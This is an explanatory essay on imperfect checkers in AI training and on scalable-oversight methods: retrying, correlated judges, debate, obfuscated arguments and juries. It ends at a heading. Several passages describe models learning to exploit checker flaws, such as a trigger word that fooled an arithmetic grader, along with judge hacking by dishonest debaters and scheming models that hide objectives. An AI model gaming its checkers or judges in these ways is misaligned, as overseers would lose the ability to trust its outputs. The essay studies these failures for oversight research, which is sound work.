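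Retrying can even make results worse, because tasks differ in difficulty. The easy ones pass early, and the later acceptances come mostly from the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues modeled this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. In their calculation, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and Llama solves easy tasks 87 percent of the time and hard ones 13 percent. The tests pass all the correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. As a result, 16 percent of the programs accepted at the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42 percent at the second and 58 percent at the third. In their experiments, when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four language models they plotted.

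In the extreme case, the learner can't answer a question at all, so every attempt is wrong. If the refuter misses one error in five, a single attempt has a 20 percent chance of passing, but there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of 20 attempts will pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes heavy sampling as a "probability amplifier" for this reason. The wrong answers that pass can end up in the next model's training data.

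### Second checks and shared blind spots

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If either check can reject a conjecture, a wrong one passes only when both miss it, so the miss rate falls from 20 to 4 percent and the share of accepted conjectures that are wrong falls to about 16 percent. But either check can also falsely refute a correct conjecture, so the false-refutation rate rises from 10 to 19 percent.

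In practice, checks often fail on the same cases. Suppose all the checks miss the same tenth of the wrong conjectures, and each check misses the rest independently, at a rate that keeps its overall miss rate at 20 percent. False refutations remain independent.

| Number of checks, any of which can reject | False-refutation rate | Accepted conjectures that are wrong, independent checks | Accepted conjectures that are wrong, shared blind spot |
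|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% | 35% |
| 3 | 27% | 4% | 36% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.2% | 40% |

When the checks share a blind spot, the third check already makes the result slightly worse, because it can't catch errors in the blind spot but still rejects some correct conjectures. A majority vote among three independent checks would lower the false-refutation rate to about 3 percent, but 30 percent of accepted conjectures would still be wrong.

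*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checkers that developers use in training language models. One of these studies found that nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) estimates the correlation between repeated checks in a pilot, then uses the estimate to decide how to spend a computing budget. It would make sense to estimate the correlation between human reviewers too before hiring a second and third.

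### A learner that adapts to the refuter

All these figures depend on a fixed miss rate. But a learner that trains on the refuter's verdicts will produce more of whatever the refuter accepts. If this raises *m* from 0.2 to 0.5 while *p* and *f* stay the same, the refuter accepts 400 wrong conjectures along with the 180 correct ones, and 69 percent of accepted conjectures are wrong.

A rise of that size can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose the 800 wrong answers include 700 plain errors, of which the refuter misses 10 percent, and 100 convincing ones, of which it misses 90 percent. The refuter then accepts 70 plain errors and 90 convincing ones, an overall miss rate of 20 percent. If the learner only imitates its accepted answers, more than half of its wrong answers in the next round will be convincing ones, and the miss rate will rise to 55 percent.

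However, the learner also imitates the 180 correct answers, so *p* rises from 20 to 53 percent, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls to 35 percent. The 69 percent figure applies only to a learner that gets better at convincing the refuter without getting better at the task. If the learner keeps imitating accepted answers, plain errors die out, while correct answers and convincing errors stay at a ratio of two to one because the refuter accepts 90 percent of each. A third of the answers stay wrong, and the refuter misses 90 percent of them. If the refuter accepted 95 percent of the convincing errors, they would increase relative to correct answers every round and outnumber them after 13 rounds.

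Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a theory of this process for a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a question and shifts towards those that score above the group's average. They describe the refuter by a single number, *J* = 1 − *m* − *f*, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, it changes over time as

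d*w*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the scores. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. Wrong answers die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below. At exactly zero the model drifts. As long as *J* is positive, the refuter's errors only slow the learning down. Even a small rate of false refutations has a lasting effect on speed, since *w* eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*².

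When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems and corrupted the verdicts at random, learning did reverse at *J* = 0. At *J* = 0.3, missed errors did somewhat more harm than false refutations. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the model scored 14.6 when most of the wrong verdicts were missed errors and 16.0 when most were false refutations, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts.

The refuter in the earlier example has a *J* of 0.7, and even with a miss rate of 0.5 its *J* would be 0.4. Because *J* is positive in both cases, the theory predicts that wrong answers will die out. But this prediction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If a refuter accepts one kind of error more often than it accepts correct answers, its *J* for that kind is in effect negative, and a learner that can find the error is rewarded for repeating it.

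Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a learner can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment they describe, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's share of correct answers fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when the checker did not have this flaw. In another version, where a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it because correct answers earned more reward. These checkers were programs, but experiments have also found that training a model can make human raters miss a larger share of its errors. Nobody yet has a theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors, and Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field.

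### When nobody sees the problem

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth draws a gloomier conclusion from the same mechanism. He argues that the usual engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works only for problems that somebody sees. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting its errors, so the dashboard improves while customers' software fails silently. In his view, RLHF similarly fixes some of the problems that raters notice and selects for the ones they overlook. He thinks this happens even in weak models, because the selection doesn't require a model to deceive anyone deliberately.

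Wentworth adds cases in which nobody hides anything. A medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder and doesn't know it can explode. If one adviser warns him and another offers a harmless explanation, he can't tell which is right, and hearing them debate won't help much because he lacks the background to follow. In debates between models, winning by exploiting this kind of weakness is called judge hacking. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test would have revealed the harm, which became apparent only after decades of large-scale use.

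Other people may still notice an error that is hidden from the rater. The executive's customers will notice that their software doesn't work. An auditor can take a random sample of accepted answers and spend a day on each one instead of ten minutes. If 5 percent of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A fresh judge may not share the blind spot that the learner has been exploiting. Wentworth anticipates part of this objection, noting that large organisations hide problems all the time without destroying humanity. He answers that such problems usually come to light only after a disaster, and that disasters have been survivable so far because human capabilities were limited.

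Audits and fresh judges also lose their value if the learner trains on their verdicts, because it will adapt to them too. Gupta and Joshi report that developers retrained one model judge to resist the phrases that had fooled it. This prevented collapse in training, but a new search still found phrases that got 9 to 31 percent of wrong answers past the retrained judges. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfectly reliable checker had to replace the faulty one at every second training step to prevent collapse, and the model still kept producing the trigger.

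The arithmetic above makes it hard to dispute that the process selects for hidden errors. It is less clear that iteration must then fail, because it fails only if nothing else exposes those errors in time. When a program crashes in front of customers, the crash exposes the error in time. The harm from leaded petrol took decades to expose, and the lord has no auditor who knows more chemistry than he does.

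### What a learner can recover from an imperfect teacher

Mathematicians have studied the mildest form of the problem as a game. Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a whole number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once. (Alfréd Rényi independently proposed a similar game.) Without lies, 20 questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Asking each question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ, could take 41. According to *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (2007), Pelc showed that the minimum is 25.

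Twenty-four questions can't be enough, because each number could produce 25 sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie might fall. A million numbers would need 25 million sequences, but 24 yes-or-no answers can form fewer than 17 million. With 25 questions, the numbers need 26 million sequences, and more than 33 million exist. *LIAR!* (Spencer, Dumitriu and Yan, 2003) extends this count to *K* lies in *Q* answers. The number of possibilities the questioner can search is about 2^*Q* divided by the number of ways to place *K* lies among *Q* answers.

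A fixed number of lies therefore adds only a few questions, but a fixed fraction can do more harm. Spencer and Winkler (1992) proved in *Three Thresholds for a Liar* that the questioner can always win if the fraction of lies is below a threshold, using a number of questions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities, but can't guarantee a win above it. The threshold depends on the rules, but it can't exceed one half, since a person who may lie half the time can answer alternately as if the number were 3 and as if it were 7.

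*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, 2017) studies a setting closer to conjecture and refutation. The learner proposes a model, and the user accepts it or points out a specific mistake. The user's response is right with a probability above one half, but a wrong response may be the most damaging one possible. The learner can still find the correct model efficiently if the possible models are linked in a graph where every true correction lies on a shortest path from the current proposal to the correct model.

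The algorithm resembles a standard method that lowers the weight of a contradicted hypothesis instead of deleting it. Suppose reports are right 80 percent of the time, and the learner multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.8 when a report agrees with it and by 0.2 when one doesn't. If the learner gets ten reports on cases where the true hypothesis and a rival disagree, and eight are right, the true hypothesis ends up with 4⁶, or 4,096, times the rival's weight. A learner that deletes contradicted hypotheses would have deleted both, because each was contradicted at least twice.

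The same idea works for a learner that only receives labelled examples. Angluin and Laird assumed that each label is wrong independently with probability η. The learner can then choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees with a share η of them, and a rule that is wrong in a share ε of cases disagrees with a share η + ε(1 − 2η). If ε is 0.1 and a fifth of the labels are false, the true rule disagrees with 20 percent of the labels and the wrong rule with 26 percent, and enough examples will reveal the difference. If two fifths are false, the shares are 40 and 42 percent, and the learner needs about nine times as many examples. If half are false, the gap disappears because every label is then a coin flip, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains.

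Malicious errors do far more damage. Suppose two rules disagree on 5 percent of cases, and an opponent can supply 48 of 1,000 examples, choosing both the cases and their labels. About 48 of the 952 honest examples will favour the true rule. The opponent supplies 48 that favour the other, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. In general, an opponent who supplies a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can hide an error of size ε. Emamjomeh-Zadeh's learner can withstand much more because every honest correction concerns a mistake in its current proposal, whereas most honest examples here concern cases on which the two rules agree.

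Recovery requires that true reports outweigh false ones on the cases that separate the correct hypothesis from its rivals, and that the correct hypothesis still be a candidate. The overall error rate therefore doesn't show whether recovery is possible. Someone who believes that 1900 was a leap year may label nearly every other year correctly, but they will mislabel 1900 every time, even when it is the one case that matters. Asking them again, or asking others who share the belief, won't help.

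Scattered mistakes are easier to find, even without a second opinion. In *First, Debug the Test Oracle*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2015) looked for wrong verdicts in software testing by comparing tests that ran similar lines of code, since such tests usually have similar results. They flagged verdicts that differed from those on similar tests, and on average more than 75 percent of the flagged verdicts were errors. But this method depends on the verdicts on similar tests being right, so it would miss the errors if a tester misjudged a whole group of similar cases in the same way.

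A teacher who admits ignorance causes much less trouble than one who guesses. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) extended Angluin's L\* to a teacher who may answer "don't know" and may offer facts of the form "if this string belongs, so does that one". Several languages may be acceptable, and the learner needs to find only one. A solver fills in the unknown answers to fit everything the teacher has said.

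One example has two tokens at opposite ends of a track with an even number of places. The tokens always move at the same time and in opposite directions, and the task is to prove that they never collide on any track of even length. The learner looks for a set of arrangements that includes every starting position, excludes every arrangement with one free place between the tokens, and contains every arrangement that a move can produce from one already in the set. The teacher may not know whether an arrangement belongs in the set, but can say that if it does, the arrangement after the next move must belong too. The set of arrangements with an even number of places between the tokens meets all three conditions, because each move changes the gap by two or leaves it the same.

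Stan and colleagues let the teacher leave questions unanswered but not answer them falsely. A human refuter can meet that condition only by recognising which questions they can't answer correctly. The person who is sure about 1900 would give the wrong answer instead of saying "don't know".

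## Whether judging is easier than producing

People often judge work they could not have done themselves. Someone who can't play football can still tell which team is winning, and someone who can't build a phone can tell which of two phones has the longer battery life. If all work were like this, a human refuter could keep up with a machine that knows more than they do.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Managers, for example, assess their employees in a fraction of the time it would take to do the employees' jobs. Leike wanted to build a model that does alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, so that people could spend their time evaluating its results. This saves effort only if evaluating the research is easier than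 doing it.

He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of the decisions. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed on 62.5 percent, so the 77 percent is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since two committees with the same blind spot will agree about the papers it affects.

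Leike listed exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. Buyers of food supplements would need a laboratory to find out what is in them, and many supplements don't contain what is on the label. Work designed to deceive is especially hard to judge. An attacker who controls only the random numbers in a model's training can plant a hidden behaviour in the model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will approve the training code. A reviewer also has to judge code that might be dangerous without running it, and may find it easier to rewrite the program from scratch.

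In most of the favourable examples, the judge sees the product at work, as when spectators watch the match or customers use the phone. With the supplement and the unrun code, the judge has to infer what the product will do by examining it.

Leike also argued that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human researchers would be stuck too, because whoever found a solution couldn't convince anyone else. This is a fair reply to people who trust human research but reject a machine's only because they think nobody can evaluate it. But readers of a colleague's paper also rely on the colleague's honesty and on knowing how people usually go wrong. They can't rely on either when the research comes from a model that developers have trained to win approval.

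### The buyer who cannot tell good work from bad

John Wentworth, who expects repeated testing to fail when nobody sees the problem, takes the opposite view from Leike. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he argued that buyers who lack expertise can't tell good work from bad, so they usually get bad work. One of his examples is Louis XV of France, who could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine but couldn't have told a real one from a fake, because nobody at the time had a standard way of testing whether a medicine worked.

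Jonathan Paulson, one of Wentworth's readers, objected that this proves too much. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself and the head of Boeing could not design an aircraft, but their companies produce both. Wentworth replied that outsourcing usually succeeds for other reasons. The buyer could have done the work, or wants only to keep up appearances, or is buying a standard product that other experts monitor. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done nearly any single part of the iPhone work, and that Boeing's planes are probably far worse than they could be. The Boeing claim is hard to test, because one could say the same of almost any product.

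Another reader pointed out that a buyer needs no expertise if the result is plain to see. Anyone could see that Apollo 11 had landed on the Moon, and an ordinary clinical trial could show that a new vaccine worked. Wentworth mostly accepted this. But he rejected the idea that buyers who can't verify a result could ask someone else how to verify it, because they would then have to judge that person's answer. He thinks they need to learn more about the subject themselves.

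Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid for an app to keep track of his customers, and it was slow and full of bugs. A third reader in the exchange remarked that nobody needs to know programming to notice that, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But the uncle couldn't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one before paying.

So the uncle could refute finished apps well enough, but each one cost him too much. If a model could write him a new app every hour for almost nothing, he could keep rejecting slow ones until he got a fast one. This would work only for faults he can notice, so he would still accept a fast app that leaked his customers' addresses.

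### Checking a counterexample, finding one, and showing that none exists

Complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem takes, helps explain why Leike and Wentworth can both find good examples. Suppose someone claims that nobody can divide a particular list of 100 very long whole numbers into two groups with the same total. A person might face three tasks in dealing with this claim.

- Checking a counterexample is easy. If someone presents a division, the person adds up both groups and compares the totals.
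- Finding a counterexample may be very hard. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide the list. Better methods than trying them all exist, but for every known method the work can grow exponentially with the length of the list.
- Showing that there is no counterexample is sometimes trivial. If all the numbers add up to an odd total, no equal division can exist. But when the total is even, nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short.

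Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer efficiently. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. The question "Does an equal division exist?" belongs to NP because the division itself is the proof. The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.

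Leike cited the widespread belief that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. This supports his argument when the machine produces the division and the person checks it. But most computer scientists also believe that NP and co-NP differ. If they do, then some lists that cannot be divided equally have no short proof that they can't, whatever proof system we use.

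Many of the conjectures people would like to accept from a machine are claims that no counterexample exists, such as "this program is right for every input" or "this plan has no fatal flaw". To accept such a claim with certainty, a person has to do the same job as Angluin's teacher answering an equivalence query. Rice's theorem, which Leike also mentions, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour. A machine can sometimes settle the matter with a formal proof, but only if such a proof exists and somebody has stated the claim precisely.

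These results concern the hardest cases as problems grow, so a particular program may still be easy to verify. They also measure computing time, not human understanding. Still, they show that help would be most useful in finding counterexamples. A refuter who rejects a conjecture only after checking a counterexample will have a low false-refutation rate. Their miss rate depends on whether anyone finds a counterexample, and a machine could search for one.

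### Dividing the question

Dividing a hard question into easier ones can help a judge. Suppose a company wants the total of 1,024 receipts, and the person responsible has time to read a receipt or add two numbers but little else. They can ask for the total of the first 512 receipts and the total of the last 512, then add the two answers. Whoever answers those questions can divide them again. After ten divisions, each question concerns a single receipt.

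In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed training models this way and called the method iterated amplification. A person answers questions with help from several copies of a model, which answer the subquestions. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers on its own. In the next round, copies of the new model help the person, so the person can take on harder questions.

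In the same year, Leike and others proposed recursive reward modelling, which divides up the work of judging an answer rather than the work of producing it. To train a model that writes annual reports, for instance, developers would first train simpler models to check totals and look for contradictions. Raters would use these models to help them judge the reports, and developers would train the report-writing model on their ratings. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike says that the method can't be extended indefinitely but only has to go far enough for people to supervise alignment research.

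Dividing a question into parts also creates more opportunities for error. Adding up the receipts takes 1,023 additions. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only 36 percent. In iterated amplification, a mistake can also pass into the training of the next model, which can then repeat it when helping with later questions.

### Two debaters and a judge

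In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge avoids most of this work by looking only at the part of the answer that a debater disputes.

1. Two models, usually copies of the same one, receive a question and take opposing answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can respond to what the other has said.
3. After a fixed number of turns, the judge picks the winner.
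4. In training, the winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so both learn to do whatever persuades the judge.

Suppose Alice claims that the 1,024 receipts come to $50,000, and Bob denies it. Alice has to state the total for each half. If her overall total is false, either the two figures don't add up to it or at least one of them is false. Bob points out the bad sum or picks a false half, and Alice divides that half again. After ten rounds, they reach a single receipt, which the judge reads. If Alice's figures are all correct, any half Bob disputes will lead to a receipt that shows the amount she stated.

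Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that in such a game it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also proved a theorem about how far the game can extend a judge's reach. A judge who works efficiently but alone can settle the questions in P. If one debater may offer a proof, the judge can settle those in NP. With two debaters who play optimally and a number of turns that grows only polynomially, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In symbols, the right answer is "yes" exactly when

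∃*a*₁ ∀*b*₁ ∃*a*₂ ∀*b*₂ … the judge decides for Alice,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are Alice's statements and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are Bob's. In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement such that, whatever Bob replies to that, and so on, she wins.

The proof uses the same halving as the receipts, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches it briefly. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps ends in "yes". She writes down what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob picks the half he thinks she got wrong. After 100 rounds of this, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

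PSPACE includes all of NP and co-NP, so it covers claims that may have no short proof. If Alice claims that nobody can divide the 100 numbers equally, Bob can refute her by presenting an equal division. An optimal player would find one if it existed, so the judge can treat Bob's failure as proof that Alice is right. Instead of requiring Alice to show that no counterexample exists, the debate requires Bob to find one.

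The outcome then depends on how good Bob is. The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which for a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take more computing power than any real computer has. It also assumes that the judge applies the rules and makes the final check correctly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. The question must also have a definite answer that follows from steps small enough to check, and training must produce debaters who play well.

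Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, looked for ways an honest debater could lose. In their set-up, one expert honestly defends the correct answer and another defends a clearly worse one. They would have counted a dishonest strategy that reliably won on some question as a negative result. A related worry, which *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* concedes, is that if a dishonest player can argue forever, a human judge cannot tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one.

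### A flaw that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Christiano later described a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives an argument with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the flaw, despite knowing it must contain one.

Showing that a claim is false can be easier than finding a counterexample. Suppose Alice claims that a particular 600-digit number has no divisor between 1 and 10³⁰⁰. Bob runs a standard test and learns within seconds that the number isn't prime, so it must have a divisor in that range. But the test doesn't reveal the divisor, and if the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows how to find it with an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

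Alice now divides the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which, so he has to guess. It takes about 1,000 halvings to reach a single candidate, and one wrong guess leads him away from the divisor. At the end the judge tries the candidate, finds that it doesn't divide the number, and decides for Alice. She didn't need to know where the divisor was either, so lying took her no effort.

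The judge would have seen the same debate if the number had been prime. Siding with Bob whenever he insists that there is a flaw somewhere would lead the judge to reject true claims, but the judge would accept false ones by siding with Alice whenever Bob can't locate a flaw. In this example, Bob could resolve this by showing the judge his test. But an expert who recognises a bad argument from long experience may have nothing comparable to show.

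Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two replies. The first, doubly-efficient debate (2023), drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. If a person could in principle settle the question by following a written procedure of reasonable length, the honest debater can win with computation that grows only polynomially, and the judge needs much less. Checking the receipts meets this condition, because once Bob has added them up himself, he can tell at every division which half is wrong. Finding the divisor of the 600-digit number does not, because nobody knows an efficient procedure that would tell him where it lies.

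Their second proposal, prover-estimator debate (2025), addresses obfuscated arguments directly. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, and doesn't have to say which part is false. Alice must then choose a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

Suppose Alice divides the range into 1,000 parts, and Bob gives each a 99.9 percent chance of containing no divisor. If we treat the parts as independent, the chance that none contains a divisor is only 37 percent, so Alice hasn't made her case. To make it, she would have to show that Bob is badly wrong about some part, and she can't, because she knows no more about the parts than he does.

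Unfortunately, it would also count against her if the number were prime. Each part would then be certain to contain no divisor, but the difference between 99.9 and 100 percent is too small to contest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore guarantee success only under a stability assumption, roughly that very small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion. An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend on 1,000 near-certainties. Mathematicians have such arguments for primes, but nobody knows how many of the questions we would want to ask a superhuman model can be answered with one.

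### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Debates can be extremely long, so it matters how much of one the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated this in 2026 by counting the bits (0s and 1s) of the transcript and input that the judge must inspect.

Their method is a form of cross-examination. It represents a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts her work. The judge reads that gate's number, output and two inputs, and checks only that gate. If the circuit has *m* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits, which is about 33 for a billion gates.

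They then applied the same trick to the judge's own work. If an efficient judge can settle a question after reading a whole debate, Alice can write out every step of that judge's reasoning and Bob can point to a faulty one. So for every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and random spot checks would reduce that by at most three bits.

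Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an input of a million bits would need only about 20 queries, however complex the problem is. Their bounds suggest that this is a minimum. If the judging procedure takes 10¹² gates, the bound is 43 queries. That is still small, and most of the bits queried only give the number of the gate, so the judge decides only once whether something is right or wrong.

Like the 2018 theorem, this one assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens without it, and how the count changes when the judge has to consult human values instead of checking a gate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle and looks for protocols that settle many kinds of problem with few queries to it. Such a protocol's answers can be no better than the human judgements the oracle represents.

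### Judges with predictable errors

If one judgement decides a whole debate, a dishonest debater only has to find one question that the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge of the receipts always reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, and so misreads 1 percent of them. The judge would be right about 99 percent of receipts in a random sample, but would misread about ten of the 1,024 receipts. Alice can claim a false total, put the whole falsehood on one of those ten, and state the amount that the judge will mistakenly see there. Even if Bob plays perfectly and leads the judge to the false figure, the judge will misread the receipt and decide for Alice.

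Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors of this kind can let a dishonest debater win. This is a clear case of judge hacking. A judge who made the same number of errors at random would be much harder to exploit, because Alice couldn't predict them.

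Alice doesn't need to understand the judge's handwriting problem either, since training on the judge's verdicts will teach her where to put her false figures. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a model as the judge. They think that with current models and protocols, training will lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters.

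Supporters of debate have acknowledged this weakness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers might argue from debate training that a system is safe, and what they would have to assume. Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, note that this sketch identifies systematic human error as a weak point. They consider a judge who makes a limited number of errors in unknown places, and look for ways to strengthen the protocol, though they expect these to solve only part of the problem.

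Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest replacing the single judge with a diverse jury. The usual argument for juries is the Condorcet jury theorem. As Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei state it in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, adding reviewers makes the majority more accurate if the reviewers judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If seven independent jurors each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 97 percent of the time.

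The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single juror when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. On a question that exploits a common misconception, each juror might have only a 20 percent chance of being right, and a majority of seven would then be right 3 percent of the time. A dishonest debater will look for such questions, so the proposal depends on having diverse jurors as well as many of them. If only three of the seven hold the misconception and the other four are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority will be right 63 percent of the time, which still leaves the dishonest debater a better than one-in-three chance.

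Diversity is also hard to get. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel of *K* judges reduces the variance of its error when the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. It implies that the panel is worth about

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made up of copies of one language model had correlations of about 0.95 on one test, so a jury of seven would be worth 1.04 judges. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent. People differ from one another in ways that copies of a model don't, but a jury of people who went to similar schools and read the same newspapers will share some misconceptions too.

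Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata stress that a jury has to be reliable on the worst claim a debater can steer it towards, not just on average. They leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether a jury should include both people and models.

### Questions that stay matters of judgement

The receipts, gates and divisors all end in a step that a careful person can check, but many questions don't. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the research developers would most like to hand over to machines lacks such a step.

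Bowkis and colleagues start from Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, and fuzzy ones, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". They point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it.

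Their main example is deciding whether a new AI model is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Developers can't safely find out by releasing the model and waiting to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. For instance, they might train a smaller model to scheme and see whether their tests catch it. If the tests do, someone has to judge how relevant that result is to the new model. A debate can narrow the dispute to that question, but the judge still has to answer it, and experts may disagree. The town considering whether to close one of its two schools has the same problem. It can divide the decision into questions about birth rates, bus routes and property taxes, but each question requires a forecast.

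Bowkis and colleagues add that even correct answers to the parts of a question may be hard to combine. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a model isn't scheming. Each was certain to give this result if the model isn't scheming, and had a 50 percent chance of giving it if the model is. If we start from even odds, ten independent studies would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would lower it only to 33 percent. Treating the studies as independent could therefore understate the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if there is no error in any single study.

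They think the protocols described so far have no good way of handling this. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion holds if every step holds. An overall verdict on safety, however, combines many uncertain findings whose errors are correlated, perhaps in ways nobody has noticed. Errors are likely to be more correlated across studies produced by copies of the same model than across studies by different people, and there may be far more of these studies than reviewers can read.

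Human researchers also make errors of judgement, which science has usually corrected by testing the ideas that followed from them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but think alignment research may not get a second chance, because developers could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. They also expect a machine's errors to be harder to spot than a person's. Training on human approval leaves in place the errors that people overlook, and a machine may make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for.

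Bowkis and colleagues say that division still helps as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, and that nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research. They suggest finding out by using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, and measuring how much each method improves the non-experts' verdicts.

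## Experiments on people who judge without help

The theorems about debate give the number of steps a judge has to check, but not how often a person will get one wrong. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that only experiments on people can determine that. They thought the success of debate, which Irving had helped invent, would depend on the judge's ability to reason.

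Irving and Askell worried that human judges have biases and lack specialist knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions also require more thinking than anyone can do in the time available. Debate might make up for these weaknesses or make them worse. It could improve the verdicts of judges who drop a bias once a debater points it out. But if judges enjoy hearing their biases confirmed, they will reward debaters who confirm them, and training will produce more such debaters. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they called this only an intuition.

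They proposed to start at once, with people playing the debaters, instead of waiting for models good enough to debate. In the simplest case, one person receives a conjecture and has to find out, without any debaters, whether it is wrong. Psychologists have studied something close to this since 1960.

### The 2-4-6 task

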